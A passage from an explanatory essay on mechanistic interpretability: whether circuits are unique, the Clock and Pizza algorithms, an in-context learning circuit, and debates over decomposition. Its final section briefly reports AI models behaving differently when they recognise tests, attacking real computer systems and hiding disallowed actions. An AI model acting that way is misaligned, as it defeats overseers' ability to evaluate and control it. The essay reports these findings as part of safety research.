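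Including the backups in the circuit seems right for predicting what the model does when damaged, but it is less helpful for explaining what the model does normally, when the backups contribute little. The name movers do copy the name in an intact model, so self-repair doesn't refute that part of the account. Self-repair does undermine the inference from "removing this changed nothing" to "this does nothing", which programs like ACDC rely on at every step.

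### More than one circuit

Backups are at least inactive most of the time. A harder case for uniqueness is a network with several circuits that could each do the job as it stands. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example that one can check by hand. Six components read two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and the network combines their results:

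output = v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of the values are 1, so any value combined with itself cancels out. Here v₁ is x₂, v₂ and v₃ are both x₁, v₄ and v₅ are both x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The output is x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅.

The component v₁ computes x₂ by itself. So do v₂ and v₄ together, because x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ is also x₂. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and contain no unnecessary parts, yet they share no components. The set v₁, v₂ and v₃ also seems to have no unnecessary parts, because removing any one of the three breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves a circuit that works.

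Trained networks can have the same property. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logical functions like this one and searched exhaustively for explanations. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, they found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network. These numbers grew dramatically with network size.

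Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small has more than one circuit for the IOI task. They trained a mask that switches each of the model's roughly 32,500 edges on or off, setting switched-off edges to zero. The training objective favoured circuits that had few edges, could do the task, and left the rest of the model unable to do it. They then trained a second mask with an added penalty for reusing edges from the first. One circuit had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289. Both produced the right name every time, and they shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined.

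Repeating the search 20 times gave circuits averaging about 930 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Results were similar on other tasks and in a second model, Pythia-160M. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits are real and causally relevant, but that each is one of many for a task rather than its unique mechanism.

### Does the model use these circuits?

This is strong evidence that a search for a circuit doesn't have one right answer. Chen and colleagues also claim that the alternatives are all present and active during the model's normal operation, but their own results make this harder to believe.

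One problem is that deleting the first circuit's 1,158 edges drops accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain, along with most of the rest of the model. If the second circuit could do the task independently, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

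Twenty randomly selected circuits of this size would be expected to have no edges in common, but these 20 share 11. With only those 11 edges running, the model chooses the right name more than 90% of the time. So the 20 circuits do have a common core, and the hundreds of other edges in each add less than ten percentage points. The overlap is low partly because all edges are counted equally, however little they do. The circuits overlap much more in their components than in their edges, and the first two share 64% of their components.

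The overlap also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. With Edge Pruning, a different method, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 6.4% when they only had to score the right name above the wrong one. It rose to 34%, still far from a unique circuit, when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stricter goal keeps edges that have nothing to do with the task. That may be true, but a looser goal also makes it easier for a circuit to get the right answer without working the way the full model does.

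Chen and colleagues then reduced the core to three edges, which still scored 86.7% alone. They argue that none of the three is essential, because deleting any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more. However, deleting any two cuts accuracy to about 31%, well below chance. The table of invented numbers shows the same pattern, in which deleting parts one at a time hides how important they are together.

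When they prohibited all three edges, they could no longer find a circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. They could find accurate circuits by searching separately on sentences where the answer is the first name and sentences where it is the second, but this makes the task much easier. If the answer is always the first name, a circuit can copy that name without identifying which name occurs twice.

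Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. It assumes that each edge adds its own fixed amount to the output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of those amounts. If there are vastly more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, some pair of circuits with few edges in common must have nearly the same effect. This shows that two circuits can match each other, but the theorem assumes that they also match the full model.

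A circuit found by optimization may not be one that the model uses. Training a mask over 32,500 edges could assemble a solution that the model never relies on. The three-edge core may be an example. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. In the intact model, that head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to *lower* the score of the correct name.

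On its own, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it may spread its attention over the whole sentence and lower the score of every name it finds. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. That would explain how three edges can solve the task, but the name movers solve it differently. To show that a circuit is more than a product of the search, researchers need evidence from the intact model. For example, when Wang and colleagues changed the output of the S-inhibition heads, the model switched to "John".

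### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can have different edges and still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who include one of Chen's co-authors, tested for this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They made five versions of the task that differed in how common the words were, including one that mixed rarer and more common words. They then used ACDC to extract three circuits per version from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

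In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search with new examples. Two circuits for the same range of word frequency overlapped by only 38.5% on average, compared with 36.6% for different ranges. The circuits looked specialized because those for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models, and some edges appeared only in circuits for one range.

The researchers then added the seemingly specialized edges to the common core, the edges that all five versions shared. Across the five models, these edges helped on other versions 81–97% as much as on their own. Edges from the rare-word circuits, for example, helped with common words almost as much as with rare ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three versions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits.

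They also copied the residual stream at the final position from a run on one range of words into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. This suggests that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, whichever edges ACDC keeps.

A test may find no difference because it is insensitive. To rule this out, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt given one cue and to answer from memory given another. The same procedure correctly detected two different mechanisms in these models. It could still have missed very small differences in the Pythia models. Because its circuits consist of edges between whole components, it could also have missed differences between token positions or between features inside a head.

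The evaluation method could also have hidden the variation. Researchers often keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five versions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the edges ACDC chose. The largest increase was in the largest model, where the common edges alone recovered 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Testing a circuit with these extra edges can make it seem nearly complete even when most of the computation goes through edges outside it.

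These results suggest that the many circuits for a task can be different samples of one mechanism. Copying is a favourable case, though, because it is a narrow skill whose mechanism researchers already knew. For the IOI task, the same paper cites Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced individual prompts and found that different sentence templates produced systematically different circuits. A name mover could keep its role across these circuits while receiving quite different signals. The paper also cites Dutta and colleagues (2024), who studied Llama-2 7B, a much larger model. When that model reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text. These pathways are all active in the undamaged model, so neither self-repair nor the randomness of a search can explain them.

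## Whether there is one correct way to divide a network

If one model contains several circuits for the same computation, two separately trained models might use the same algorithm but implement it with entirely different connections. Small networks trained on arithmetic are a cleaner test of this than image classifiers, because researchers can write the candidate algorithms as formulas and check which one fits.

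### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1, but they used 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually learned to arrange the numbers around a circle, giving each number a the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a fixed angle. They differed in how they computed the sum from the points for the two numbers being added.

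In the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in a transformer, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. For example, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is on the same line as the midpoint of 6 and 7.

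The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula, the midpoint's distance from the centre, makes the algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, as do 2 and 8, so the network can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

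In that network, which had its attention fixed at a constant, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A standard transformer trained on the same task behaved like a Clock. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary ReLU neurons can compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and attention strength, the networks switched sharply between the two algorithms. Some networks learned more complicated methods that fit neither description.

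McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these solutions are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. If they are right, the variety of solutions is weaker evidence against universality than it seems. The ordinary theorem implies that any number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. The several circles in a Pizza network seem to work similarly, since each one narrows down the answer and together they nearly determine it.

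Any two networks share an algorithm if the description is loose enough, such as "add the numbers". A claim that an algorithm recurs is therefore interesting only if it predicts something that correct answers alone don't guarantee. McCracken and colleagues predicted that in networks with more than one hidden layer, the number of features needed should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and their experiments confirmed it. But the difference between Clock and Pizza is still real, because networks that use them do worse on different sums.

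### The same parts in three language models

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave language models a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and then a new sentence to label. They found the same procedure in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which three groups had trained on different data.

In Qwen, about twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (here, pleasant or unpleasant) to the position of the label that follows. That position then holds the class as a key and the label as a value. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads then attend to the label positions whose keys match that class and copy their values.

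Two other parts regulate the readers. If no label has repeated, the readers mostly attend to the first word of the prompt and copy nothing useful. When one has, a signal that Gao and Gao call a gate turns the readers' attention back to the labels. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

To separate keys from values, the researchers patched activations between prompts that differed in one respect. They measured the effect on the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. When the other prompt had its labels swapped, patching the values used by eight of Qwen's readers lowered the margin by 2.16, while patching their keys raised it by 0.56. When the other prompt instead had a sentence of the opposite class before one label, patching the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 and patching the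 values barely changed it. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect, so the model does seem to use the class.

The three models divide this work among their heads differently.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers containing the readers | 21–29 of 36 | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Share of a change in the answer that 20 readers carry | about 60% | all | about half |
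| Heads that work out the new sentence's class | two heads carry 40% | spread over many | spread over many |
| Heads in the final circuit | 189 of 1,152 | 122 of 576 | 163 of 672 |

The gate also differs between models. When no label repeats, Llama still gives one of the labels 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen. Disabling the heads that detect repeated labels changed the gate signal in all three models but changed the answers as predicted only in Qwen.

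Gao and Gao note that some of the similarities would appear in any transformer that can do this task. For instance, an attention head must always attend to some position, so it needs a default when it has nothing to read. Such similarities are weak evidence of what training tends to produce. The brakes are better evidence, because the architecture doesn't require them and all three models have some version of them.

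The gate seems to depend on the training data. When the researchers trained small transformers on a similar task, the networks learned the key-and-value memory but no gate. A gate appeared only when using labels that hadn't repeated led to mistakes on the training data, and then in all four networks that learned the task. Whether networks share a part may therefore depend on whether they were trained on the same problem.

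The algorithm recurs more reliably than the wiring, though the wiring can recur too. Gao and Gao examined Qwen3 models of four sizes, and the two with 36 layers had their five strongest readers in the same places and shared their five strongest brakes. The researchers don't know whether these similarities come from how the models were initialized, the order of the training data or the task itself.

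### Many heads for one role

This is quite different from a few components each doing an essential job. Removing any one of Qwen's readers lowered the margin by at most 0.09, but removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads had almost no effect. Gao and Gao's explanation is that no head can add more than 0.2 to the margin directly, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads.

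That can't be the whole explanation. If the readers differed only in how much they could write, amplifying a few of them should make up for the loss of the others. The researchers disabled seventeen of the twenty and multiplied the output of the remaining three by four. This recovered only part of the loss, and multiplying by eight made the result worse. The other readers must carry information that those three lack.

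The size of the circuit also depended on how strictly the researchers tested it. They kept a chosen set of heads running at the final position and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on a similar prompt. A set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. The final set has 189 heads, or 16% of Qwen's total, which is close to the 18% of GPT-2 small's heads that make up its IOI circuit. But the rest of the model kept running at earlier positions, so the test covers how the model reads its memory, not how it builds it.

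With 189 heads, the circuit did better than the whole model. On one set of invented labels, the margin rose from 0.55 to about 1.44, because many of the heads left out had been reducing it. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. But a circuit is faithful by Wang and colleagues' definition only if it matches the model, so an overshoot of 0.89 is a large error. The match was much closer when the labels were ordinary words like "animal" and "food": the part of the margin that depended on the examples was 2.87 in the whole model and 2.71 in the circuit.

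### When an algorithm describes a network

Saying that three models share an algorithm requires a test of whether an algorithm describes a network. In Geiger and colleagues' framework of causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if matching interventions on both give matching results.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The researcher picks an activation that supposedly holds S, runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, and copies that activation into a run on 1, 2 and 3. In the algorithm, the same swap changes S from 3 to 9, so the result should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, and matches the algorithm on other inputs, the activation plays the role of S. This test checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts, whereas causal scrubbing uses swaps that should leave performance unchanged.

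Usually no single neuron holds S, so the researcher needs a mapping from patterns of activity to values of S. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) objects that if any mapping is allowed, almost any algorithm will fit the network.

Suppose the adding network never computes a + b, but one of its layers contains enough information to identify all three inputs. The mapping could then work like a lookup table. To set S to 9 while c is 3, it replaces the layer's whole activation with the one for the inputs 9, 0 and 3. The network then outputs 12 because it adds correctly. An algorithm that starts with b + c would pass the test just as easily, so passing is no evidence of the order in which the network adds the inputs.

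The natural reply is to restrict the mappings, for example by requiring S to correspond to a direction in the activations. The transformer architecture gives some reason for this restriction, because each component starts by taking weighted sums of what it reads from the residual stream. But the restriction assumes that the network represents S as a direction, and Hewitt's steering vectors showed that a direction can have different effects at different strengths. A researcher therefore has to justify the choice of mapping on grounds other than a successful swap.

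### The argument against one true decomposition

More than one description of a network could satisfy even a sensible restriction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should expect this. It objects to the metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints" because the metaphor assumes that a network has one natural division, regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

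1. Mechanistic interpretability seeks mechanistic explanations, which show how organized parts and activities produce a phenomenon. Kästner and Crook made this case in 2024.
2. In biology, such mechanisms are nested. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism, and it has a mechanism of its own in the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real or more mechanistic than the other.
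3. Which level matters most depends on the purpose. Someone trying to detect deception may need a different description from someone trying to control a model's outputs.
4. Researchers should therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, instead of asking whether it mirrors the network's one real structure.

All of this is compatible with the existence of circuits. A circuit that lets researchers predict and change what a model does would be a good decomposition by this standard. Williams and colleagues apply the argument to feature splitting, which looks like a failure only if there is a correct number of features to find.

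The biological example doesn't fully support the conclusion, though. An account of neurons and an account of ion channels can both be correct, because ion channels are parts of neurons and complete accounts of the two have to fit together. The two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found are at the same level, and neither is part of the other, so the example gives no reason to accept both as accounts of how the model normally works.

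Williams and colleagues also appeal to explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models that cut across each other. That would allow divisions that aren't nested. For example, an anatomist can divide a body into organs or into types of tissue, and many organs contain muscle tissue. Both divisions are correct because they don't lead to conflicting predictions about what would happen if a surgeon removed something.

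One way to tell whether two descriptions of a network really disagree is to compare the results they predict for every intervention. If the predictions all match, choosing between the descriptions is a matter of convenience. For example, one feature for the word "Digital" and three features for its different uses could both be accurate. If any predictions differ, at least one description is wrong. Clock and Pizza predict different logits for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so they can't both be true of the same circuit, whatever purpose the description serves.

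### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is a unique ideal explanation of a network's behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation". A network that generalizes must have picked up some structure from its training data, and they argue that this structure contains an implicit explanation of the network's behaviour that researchers can extract.

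An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer match the network's. This is stricter than the usual faithfulness, which compares only outputs. Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit for the IOI task did fairly well on outputs, but it would do badly on this test if it computes the right name differently from the full model.

The definition doesn't settle which description to prefer, because a complete copy of the network would match every activation perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this by requiring explanations to compress in a way that helps people understand. But how much to compress and which details to leave out depend on what someone wants to understand, which is much the same consideration that Williams and colleagues start from. There is a fact about what a network computes and how it would respond to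 each intervention, but that fact may have more than one good summary.

A network may also have no good summary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their programme depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalize. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if this conjecture is false.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized mechanistic interpretability as reductionist, arguing that neural networks are complex systems that researchers are unlikely to understand by working up from small parts. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanations can be at any level and needn't treat the lowest as the most important. This addresses the charge of reductionism but not the worry about complexity, since a high-level explanation could also be too long for anyone to follow.

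Gao and Gao's results give some reason for optimism, because a few sentences can describe the main steps of their circuit even though it has 189 heads. But they chose a narrow task with two classes, and Greenblatt found no such short description of how small models choose between "is" and "was".

### Changing priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind were studying circuits in Chinchilla, one of the company's large language models. By December 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they had shifted from complete reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, measuring progress on concrete tasks.

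The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and cited self-repair and the persistent errors of SAEs. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviours that now seemed important, which involve large models and long chains of reasoning.

Its main example of the alternative came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests, but it often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to know the circuit, and SAEs did no better.

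Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on such tasks too, a standard close to the one Williams and colleagues propose. The team says it can't rule out that more time and investment would achieve the ambitious goals. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, has defended those goals. Google DeepMind sees progress in models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the methods will become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

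Anthropic, where much of the work on circuits was done, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

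Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may no longer reveal what they are doing. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

A team's change of priorities is not itself evidence against circuits, because the team could believe that every network has them and still decide that finding them would take too long to help with the models it is about to release. Google DeepMind's reasons do include evidence, such as SAE errors and self-repair, but a large team's decision to act on that evidence doesn't make it stronger.
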